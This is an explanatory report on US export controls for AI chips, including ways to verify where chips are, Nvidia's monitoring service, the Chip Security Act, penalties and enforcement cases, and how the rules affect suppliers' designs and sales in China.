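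A supplier can also have its own auditors inspect delivered chips, and may already have engineers on site. But it has a conflict of interest, because it loses a customer if it finds a problem. Independent auditors would have less of a conflict, though BIS has no system for accrediting them. Inspecting by video is cheaper than traveling to the site. The auditor tells staff which rack to open or has them hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated feed as live.

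Serial numbers are also useful when a chip breaks. If a machine sold to a company in Bangkok comes back for repair from another company, the supplier has reason to investigate. Such cases are rare because the chips seldom fail. One supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips a year. At that rate, 1,000 smuggled chips would produce four or five repair requests a year if the holder reported every failure.

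Given the low failure rate, Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden. A smuggler might still fly one chip back from China in time, but doing this for every request would be expensive and risky.

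The table gives the two researchers' effectiveness ratings, which are judgments and not test results.

| Method | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export paperwork | Low | Forgery and hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Medium | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random return requests | High | Needs a chip registry and trained embassy staff |
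| Location check by reply time | High | Works only once the chip is installed and online |

### How a location check by reply time works

A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key installed by the manufacturer and returns the result. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

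The signal had to go out and back, so half the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds:

200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer. However, radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the full speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

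The server's location determines whether that is good enough. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so an answer within 10 milliseconds to a server there rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travels at the speed of light. The same answer to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometres away. To do that, the answer would have to arrive within about 8 milliseconds, assuming the signal travels at the speed of fibre, or about 5.5 at the speed of light. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

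A quick answer shows that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment, but not who is using the chip. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, can pass every location check while a developer in Shanghai rents it, so these checks do nothing to enforce the remote-access rule. A slow answer proves even less, because the chip may be in China or the network may be congested.

The limit is hard to cheat because an owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Some systems also estimate a position from typical internet delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one version, which uses past measurements to work out the most likely location. These estimates are more precise but easier to fool. As Avellar and Grunewald note, an owner can send traffic by a longer route, or use a private high-speed line to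 make a distant chip look close. An attacker could also take over a landmark server or, if the chip's protection is weak, copy its key into an ordinary computer in Malaysia.

Little evidence on accuracy has been published. In research on ordinary internet computers in the 2000s, the typical error was around 25 kilometres in Western Europe and 100 kilometres in the United States. Those tests had plentiful landmarks and nobody trying to cheat. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, but no error figures seem to be public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approach as highly feasible within two to four years, though of "relatively low precision". Low precision matters less here because the usual question is whether a chip is in China, not which building it is in.

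Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a system with several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the value of 400 chips at $40,000 each.

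The method can't locate chips between the factory and the data center, because a chip in a crate can't respond. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, which covers that gap but only for shipments already under suspicion. A supplier could instead set a deadline for each chip to first come online and treat a missed deadline as a red flag.

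### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data to Nvidia's cloud. The service collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, memory and network errors, and software versions, and checks daily that each supported chip is genuine and has unmodified firmware. Nvidia has published the program's source code and says the program cannot change settings on the machine.

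It is less clear whether the service establishes location. In December 2025 Nvidia told Wccftech that it had technology to indicate the country where a chip is running, and Avellar and Grunewald report that the method uses communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. But Nvidia's announcement of the finished service in May 2026 does not list location verification as a feature. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* inferred that the software could detect location partly from its "compute zones", which group machines by site. That inference looks weak, because the operator's own installation supplies the zone, according to the *Inventory* page of Nvidia's user guide, so an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor".

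In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang describes Fleet Intelligence as deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. The service is of limited use against smuggling because enrolment is optional, so a smuggler can leave the program off. Its check that a chip is genuine also supports only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the chips in most of the smuggling cases.

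The service would be more useful if suppliers made enrolment a condition of sale, because they would then have a reason to visit the site if 500 chips dropped offline together. If Nvidia, for example, learned from the service's data that a customer's chips were running in China without a licence, it would also have knowledge of a violation, and General Prohibition Ten would bar it from servicing them.

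### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced that May, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. Later versions gave the Commerce Department more choice. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (*Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) listed on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, location checks through a landmark server, and other methods the Secretary of Commerce might approve.

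The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year, Commerce must require covered chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether they have been diverted. By the same deadline, it must write a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot rule out that a chip has been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering. Commerce is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

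Calling this a chip-tracking law is a little misleading, because under the March text Commerce could accept periodic audits and never require a location signal. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, although Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

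The bill is now part of the annual defence bill, which is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. If it passes with the March deadlines, the first requirements will be due in December 2027. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June began with an assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives, so firms should read the enacted wording before planning around those dates.

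The government's share of the work would be small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more employees, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate assumes that exporters and data centers do most of the checking.

### Reports that firms already owe

No general rule in force requires a data center to tell BIS where its chips are. Exporters electronically file the parties, quantities and destination of a shipment before it leaves the United States, but this filing covers only the first journey. The other requirements are monthly reports under the American exclusion in the five newly listed countries, inventory logs and twice-yearly reports under the apparently unused validated end user programme, and any conditions in an individual licence. A Japanese company that bought H100s without needing a licence may therefore have nothing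 to report to BIS until it moves or resells them.

### The objections

Opponents of built-in checks worry first about security, because any feature that answers outside messages gives attackers a target. In August 2025 Nvidia compared proposals for mandatory controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 a researcher found a way around that access. The comparison fits remote shutdown better than a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a number and gives nobody control over the chip. Still, a buyer can't easily be sure that a later update won't add further controls. That concern has some basis, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses chips that would restrict themselves in the wrong country.

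Privacy depends on what the system collects. A signed reply contains nothing about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, and a record of how heavily a company uses its chips could be valuable to its rivals. A law that required only location data would avoid most of this problem.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's announcements about its own location technology suggest that the basic method can work.

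Tracking can put off buyers even if the technology is feasible. Three companies that develop tracking technology argued in a letter to Congress that verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, according to Russia's state-owned Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026), which cited NBC. Their argument is plausible for Malaysia or Thailand, where most buyers now need a licence and BIS might approve more licences if it could check on the chips later. It is weaker for Japan or Germany, where a buyer gains nothing from being tracked.

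On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip and hand over documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by US experts that the technology was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, and it repeated in December that they contain no tracking hardware or kill switches (Nvidia). The regulator has not published evidence of a back door. China was also encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips, so the inquiry may have been partly meant to discourage purchases of Nvidia's. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, so it has fewer sales to lose there. The greater commercial risk is that buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe come to share the regulator's suspicion.

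## What happens when a violation is found

A failed location check, a repair request from a company other than the buyer or a call from BIS may be the first sign that chips have gone to a barred user. Suppose an American server builder learns in December 2026 that a Malaysian customer it believed was locally owned has a parent in Shenzhen. The builder sold this customer $50 million worth of H100 servers in August 2025 without a licence. It still maintains them, and another shipment is due to leave next week.

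### The first steps

The builder should stop the new shipment and pause maintenance on the old servers, because General Prohibition Ten now bars it from servicing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeats this prohibition in *Part 764*, among the EAR's enforcement rules. If a shipment has left but someone could still intercept it, the builder should contact BIS immediately and confirm in writing later.

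The builder should next preserve its records by switching off automatic deletion and copying the emails, phone messages, order forms, payment records and shipping papers of everyone who worked on the sale. Concealment counts against a firm when BIS sets a penalty, and misleading an investigator is a separate violation. A firm must also correct its earlier statements. If the builder told BIS that the customer was locally owned, it must notify BIS in writing as soon as it has good reason to think otherwise.

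The firm then works out what it shipped, to whom, at what price and under which classification, and who knew about the parent company. BIS recommends going back five years, since the same salesperson may have handled other doubtful customers. Evidence held in China can be hard to get. A practitioner quoted by Kharon, a risk-data company, expected Chinese companies to cooperate less now that China's law against foreign sanctions is more prominent, although some would still want to please their suppliers.

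### Whether to tell BIS

The EAR does not generally require a firm to report its own violation. But under guidelines the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) revised that September, a firm that finds a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it can expect a harsher penalty.

A voluntary self-disclosure starts with a short notice, which senior management must authorise. The firm then has 180 days to deliver a full account with supporting documents. The firm gets credit only if the notice arrives before the government has learned much the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry, so waiting to finish an internal investigation first is risky. For minor errors, such as an immaterial mistake in a shipping declaration, a brief report is enough, and BIS aims to answer within 60 days.

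A firm that discloses a violation hands over evidence against itself, and BIS can still refer the case to the Justice Department. If BIS extends the 180-day deadline, it may require the firm to give the government more time to sue. The builder in this example should probably disclose anyway, because its customer, a bank or a former employee could report the sale first, and its own files now show that it knows.

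BIS pointed sellers to voluntary self-disclosure in its guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese-owned buyers, without explaining why. The most likely reason is that the preceding year of confusion had, as Greenberg Traurig noted, left room for inadvertent violations. The guidance let data center operators keep running their chips but gave sellers no similar relief, so disclosure was a seller's main way to limit the consequences of a violation. Mentioning the procedure also made it harder for sellers to excuse staying silent. BIS stood to gain too, since disclosures can reveal other potential violations, as it notes on its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page.

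A seller that misread the rule has a decent argument for leniency, because BIS often closes good-faith misinterpretations with a warning letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors. But the sensitivity of the item can be an aggravating factor, and advanced chips are among the most sensitive commercial goods. BIS also reduces penalties if it would probably have approved a licence, but that is hard to argue when the chips were for a Chinese company's foreign data center.

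### Servers that nobody may service

A firm that discloses a possible violation has told BIS that it knows about it, so it needs BIS's permission before doing anything more with the servers. It can ask for permission when it discloses, and it should list each activity it wants to carry out, such as replacing fans or updating firmware. Permission does not cancel the firm's liability for the original sale, and moving the servers to another buyer may need a separate licence. If the firm is returning the servers to the United States, it only has to notify BIS.

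A landlord, lender or repair company that broke no rule itself can also report the violation and ask to continue its work. This matters for the Malaysian servers because the May relief covers the "servicing" of chips by genuine data center operators and does not mention their suppliers. The operator's own technicians could perhaps replace a failed part while the builder, which promised the repair in its contract, waits for permission.

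### What BIS and the courts can impose

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The flat amount dates from January 2025. It normally rises with inflation, but there was no increase for 2026 because a government shutdown interrupted the price data, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

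Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. The maximum is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A general federal sentencing law also allows fines of up to twice the gain from the crime.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company may not then take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not join it in one. To stop an imminent or continuing violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order lasting up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years.

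Adding a foreign company to the Entity List also cuts off its supplies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to prove a violation to do so. In the remote-access rule, BIS threatens foreigners involved in evasion with both listing and temporary export prohibitions.

### The ceiling on a $50 million sale

For one sale of $50 million, the civil maximum is simple to calculate:

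2 × $50 million = $100 million

BIS rarely starts there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* sets a base amount that depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. For this sale the base amounts are:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
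|---|---|---|
| The firm disclosed it | Up to $25 million | Up to $50 million |
| BIS learned of it another way | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |

Whether a case is egregious depends mainly on whether the firm was wilful or reckless, what its managers knew, and how much harm the export could do. BIS then adjusts the base amount up or down, but never above the legal maximum. It gives credit for fixing the cause, for exceptional cooperation, and for a compliance programme suited to the firm's risks. A programme can also produce evidence against the firm. If the builder's compliance staff had found the Chinese parent in 2025 and a manager had suppressed their report, the file would prove that the firm knew and chose not to disclose.

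The ceiling can exceed $100 million if the firm made many small sales. At $40,000 each, $50 million is the price of 1,250 chips. If the builder had sold them one at a time, the flat amount would apply to each sale and the ceiling would be about $468 million. A single export can also involve several violations, such as a missing licence and a false shipping declaration. In a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation, but it can pursue them all if the firm refuses to settle.

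The maximum penalty is harder to calculate for a data center that rents its chips to barred customers, because it hasn't sold them. If there is no clear transaction value, BIS may use the market value of the goods or the benefit to the violator. For 800 H100s rented to a developer in Beijing, the market value would be $32 million and the maximum penalty $64 million. If BIS instead used the operator's rental income, and that was $10 million, the maximum would be $20 million. BIS has not explained which measure it would choose under the remote-access rule.

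### What companies have paid

| Company | Conduct | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | About $1.1 billion worth of disk drives sold to Huawei | $300 million | Audits and a five-year suspended denial order |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip design tools worth about $45 million supplied to a Chinese military university | $95 million to BIS, and over $140 million in all after credits | Criminal guilty plea and probation |
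| Exyte, January 2026 | Failure to prevent transfers within a country to listed companies | $1.5 million | |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million worth of chipmaking machines sent to SMIC | $252.5 million | Two audits and a three-year suspended denial order |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72.4 million worth of sensors and software sent to Huawei | $36.2 million | Partly suspended surrender of profits |

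A seller that gains a large customer because every competitor has dropped it ought to ask why. After the United States extended its controls on Huawei in 2020, the two other main makers of disk drives announced that they had stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate ignored this unusually public warning and became Huawei's only source, maintaining that its drives were outside US jurisdiction.

*From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes how the case against the exporter Cadence turned on what it had "reason to know". A university on the Entity List bought from Cadence under another name. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was, and one of them warned colleagues to be careful about how they wrote its name. Screening the name on the order would not have identified the university, and an American parent that leaves customer checks to a local sales team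 is relying on people who earn commission on the sale.

Applied Materials shipped machines called ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary, which assembled them and sent them to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* counts 56 such reexports. They still required a licence even though the machines were assembled in Korea. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still imposed the maximum legal penalty, which Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls uncommon. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

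Bosch, a German company, spent four years selling foreign-made goods from outside the United States that were still subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) notes that Bosch reported itself while its internal investigation was still going on. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and BIS set a penalty of half the value of the exports, the maximum for a disclosed case that is not egregious. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its exports, four times Bosch's rate. The cases differ in other ways, since Applied Materials' chipmaking machines are more sensitive than Bosch's phone sensors, but the gap in penalties still gives firms a strong reason to disclose.

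The case of Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, was much smaller. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) cites it as an example of failing to stop transfers after delivery. It shows that a lawful export can be followed by an unlawful handover within the destination country.

None of the five cases concerned AI chips or mainly involved an independent distributor, the route used in many of the smuggling prosecutions. A chip maker therefore has little precedent for how BIS would treat it if a distributor diverted its products. The inquiry into TSMC's work for Sophgo might set a precedent, and the U.S. Department of Justice and the Commerce Department were still investigating Megaspeed in November.

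### How much BIS can investigate

BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and $122 million in 2026. In July 2026 it had 299 positions, 25 of them for officials stationed overseas, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. The unit covers every product under the EAR, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and Kessler told Congress that it had more cases and leads than it could handle. For 2027 the administration requested $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

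The dates of the settlements support the agency head's claim of a shortage, though he was asking for money and had reason to stress it. Applied Materials' last unlawful shipment was in July 2022, three and a half years before it settled. Cadence settled about four years after the sales at issue ended. A slow investigation can outlast the five-year limit for bringing a case unless the firm agrees to an extension.

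Congress may not provide all the money BIS requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for the whole agency in 2026, but BIS received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. More staff would help only if BIS assigned them where they were needed, and GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

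Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Peters gives some support for this, reporting that his unit's work produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than three times its budget. But a single large settlement can inflate a year's total, and deterring violations brings in no fines. A better test would be how quickly BIS opens and finishes cases.

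### Whether the penalties deter

Kessler complained that many businesses had viewed export controls as "a cost of doing business" before the Trump administration. By his figures, BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The comparison favors the Trump administration, since penalties were low in 2024 and the record Seagate penalty came in 2023, under Biden.

The large penalties exceeded what the companies made on the unlawful sales. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than double its net profit on the drives. Bosch made $11.4 million and paid about three times that. Applied Materials paid more than it could have earned on the machines, but its penalty equaled only about two weeks of the company's profits, which were roughly $7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year.

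Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught and the seller's margin. Suppose a chip maker earns $25 million on an unlawful $50 million sale. At the maximum penalty of $100 million, the sale loses money on average if the chance of a penalty exceeds 25 percent. At the rate Seagate paid, about 27 percent of the sales value, the penalty would be $13.6 million, and the chip maker would still profit even if BIS caught it every time. A server builder with a 10 percent margin would earn only $5 million on the same sale. It would lose money on average if the chance of a penalty exceeded 5 percent at the maximum penalty, or about 37 percent at the Seagate rate. Fines are therefore a weaker deterrent for the most profitable companies in the trade.

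The threat of losing export privileges is credible against a mid-sized server builder or a foreign distributor, but much less so against a company that the American AI industry cannot do without. Those who think the size of fines doesn't matter usually argue that no chip company could survive a denial order, which takes those privileges away. BIS activated one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 for breaching an earlier settlement, and within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. But that July, after President Trump intervened, BIS lifted the order in return for a $1 billion penalty and $400 million held in escrow. A denial order against a leading American chip maker would also hurt its customers, including the US government, and BIS suspended the orders in both the Seagate and the Applied Materials cases. Smugglers can get around a denial order by registering a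 new company.

Executives have more to fear than their companies because they can go to prison, a penalty the company can't absorb as a business expense. Peters wants higher fines for companies and contrasts the flat maximum with the $1.2 million available for arms exports. Raising the flat maximum to that level would change nothing for sales above $600,000, where the alternative maximum of twice the transaction value is already higher. To strengthen deterrence for large chip orders, Congress would have to raise that multiple, or BIS would have to catch more violators and agree to fewer settlements below the maximum.

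## How the rules shape a supplier's sales and products

A supplier to China has to design around limits that BIS may change after the supplier has paid for the design and ordered the parts. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the export controls, but its 2025 losses on the chip were almost 18 times the $252.5 million that Applied Materials paid for breaking them. Since 2025, a supplier's sales have also depended on the Chinese government letting customers buy.

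### Chips designed for China

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. The general rule that followed in October covered a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power the same and slowed the connections. The A800, announced that November, was an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the H100's speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second for the H800 in March 2023.

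In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the current measures, TPP and performance density. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so it now needed a licence, as did the A800. Nvidia also lists the L40S data center chip and the RTX 4090 gaming card among the products affected, neither of which it had made specifically for China.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had far less computing power but very fast memory, which suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Each new restriction thus covered a strength that Nvidia had kept in its previous product for China.

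Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy, equal to about 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. AMD, which had designed its MI308 for the same market, took a charge of about $800 million in the following quarter, also about 10 percent of its revenue. AMD later received licences, sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, and reversed about $360 million of the charge.

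| Nvidia product for China | How it differed | What stopped or limited sales |
|---|---|---|
| A800, from November 2022 | Slower connections than the A100 | BIS's October 2023 rule |
| H800, from March 2023 | Slower connections than the H100 | BIS's October 2023 rule |
| H20, from early 2024 | Much less computing power than the H100 | US licence demand in April 2025, then Chinese pressure on buyers |
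| RTX Pro 6000D, from summer 2025 | Slower, cheaper type of memory | Chinese regulator's instructions in September 2025 |
| H200, licensed since February 2026 | Same chip that Nvidia sells elsewhere | Chinese import limits; Nvidia stopped shipping by November 2026 |

### Permission from two governments

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 chip, and BIS began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to share the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that month that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast but thought it could sell as much as $5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded. In November, according to Fortune, the company said its data center chip sales to China were essentially nil. It had made about $60 million from the new licences, just over 1 percent of the $5 billion it had thought possible.

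The Chinese government had discouraged the purchases. In August 2025 officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to need no US license. Soon afterwards, customs officers began checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. In November Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centers that received state money. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any they had already installed.

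Complying with American law also got Nvidia into legal trouble in China. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker products. They said this broke the terms on which they had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia points out that the US controls had required it to weaken the products.

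The H200 met the same resistance. Nvidia has had licences for it since February 2026, but by late July it had shipped only a fraction of what they allowed. The company took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. It also could not get its Chinese customers to pay any of the 25 percent US tariff on the chips.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an eight-chip H200 server offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Chinese officials had reportedly told developers that they could buy limited quantities of the chips to train models but should prefer Chinese processors to run them.

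Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the six months to late October. Some may be stock that Nvidia or its partners had not yet recorded as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

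### Rare earths as a bargaining counter

China has comparable leverage over the United States through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and some foreign factories soon ran short of magnets.

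The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed to restart rare-earth shipments. The software suppliers lost a major market and regained it in about five weeks, though what their products could do had not changed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then linked the return of H20 sales to the same negotiations, saying officials had put it in the trade deal "with the magnets".

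China went further in October 2025, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The proposal closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it in the same truce that paused the Affiliates Rule.

Sales of a supplier's product can therefore depend on a dispute about magnets. The supplier's compliance department can work out whether a chip exceeds a threshold, but it can't predict as reliably what either government will give up in negotiations.

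### The position in late 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. In the previous quarter, such shipments made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or under $890 million. The October quarter's sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for that period.

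In August Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108 billion, give or take 2 percent, and assumed no sales of data center computing products in China. Revenue came to $115.8 billion, and the company would have beaten its forecast even without its sales there.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Chinese import limits are one likely reason, but Nvidia was also under congressional investigation over Megaspeed. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China and links to a report that the board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to Deccan Chronicle, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics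 are making major changes in our marketplace".

Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue this quarter, again with no data center computing sales in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It issued that forecast two days before BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, so its next results will be the first indication of what that rule costs.

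Nvidia may still sell a lot to China without licences. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the controls. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, nearly 15 times the value of the H200-family chips sold in the October quarter. The orders complicate Nvidia's statement in August that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center computing market. But Nvidia has not yet filled them, and before it does, BIS could tighten the limits or Beijing could tell the buyers to cancel, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

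### Deciding whether to make the product

Suppose a new chip for China costs $500 million to prepare. If both governments allow it for two years, it earns $2 billion before that cost. In the simplest case, a ban in the first year comes before any sales. If *p* is the chance of a ban:

expected profit = (1 − *p*) × $2 billion − $500 million

On average, the product makes money as long as the chance of a ban is below 75 percent. But a supplier usually has to order chips and memory months before delivery. If a ban would also leave it with $1 billion of stock that nobody else wants, the break-even point falls to 50 percent.

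| Chance of a first-year ban | Expected profit with no stranded stock | Expected profit if a ban strands $1 billion of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $1 billion | $750 million |
| 50% | $500 million | Zero |
| 75% | Zero | Loss of $750 million |

Needing permission from both governments lowers the supplier's expected profit more than needing it from either one alone. If the supplier sees an 80 percent chance that Washington will allow the chip and a 50 percent chance that Beijing will, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that both will allow it is 40 percent. The expected profit is then $300 million before counting the stock risk, which turns it into an expected loss of $300 million. In practice the decisions are not independent, since the two governments bargain with each other.

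The date of the ban also matters. If the $2 billion comes in evenly over the two years, the product recovers its $500 million preparation cost in six months. The H800 was on sale for about seven months before BIS restricted it, the A800 for about eleven, and the H20 for a little over a year, so the product in this example would have recovered its cost in each of those periods. The H20 ban cost Nvidia so much because it came when the company had large amounts of stock and parts on order.

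A supplier can reduce the risk by ordering smaller batches, although it may then pay more for each chip and run short if sales go well. It can also offer Chinese customers a chip that it sells elsewhere. Nvidia took a charge on the H200 that was less than a tenth of the one it took on the H20, probably in part because it could sell H200s to other customers. But a supplier has to make commitments early even for a chip it can sell worldwide. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, and a restriction on several large markets at once could leave it with more parts than it could use.

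### What the controls cost other suppliers

Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied the wider cost in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used data on which companies supply which customers to find American firms whose Chinese customers had come under export controls, mainly through the Entity List. They compared these firms with other American firms before and after the restrictions.

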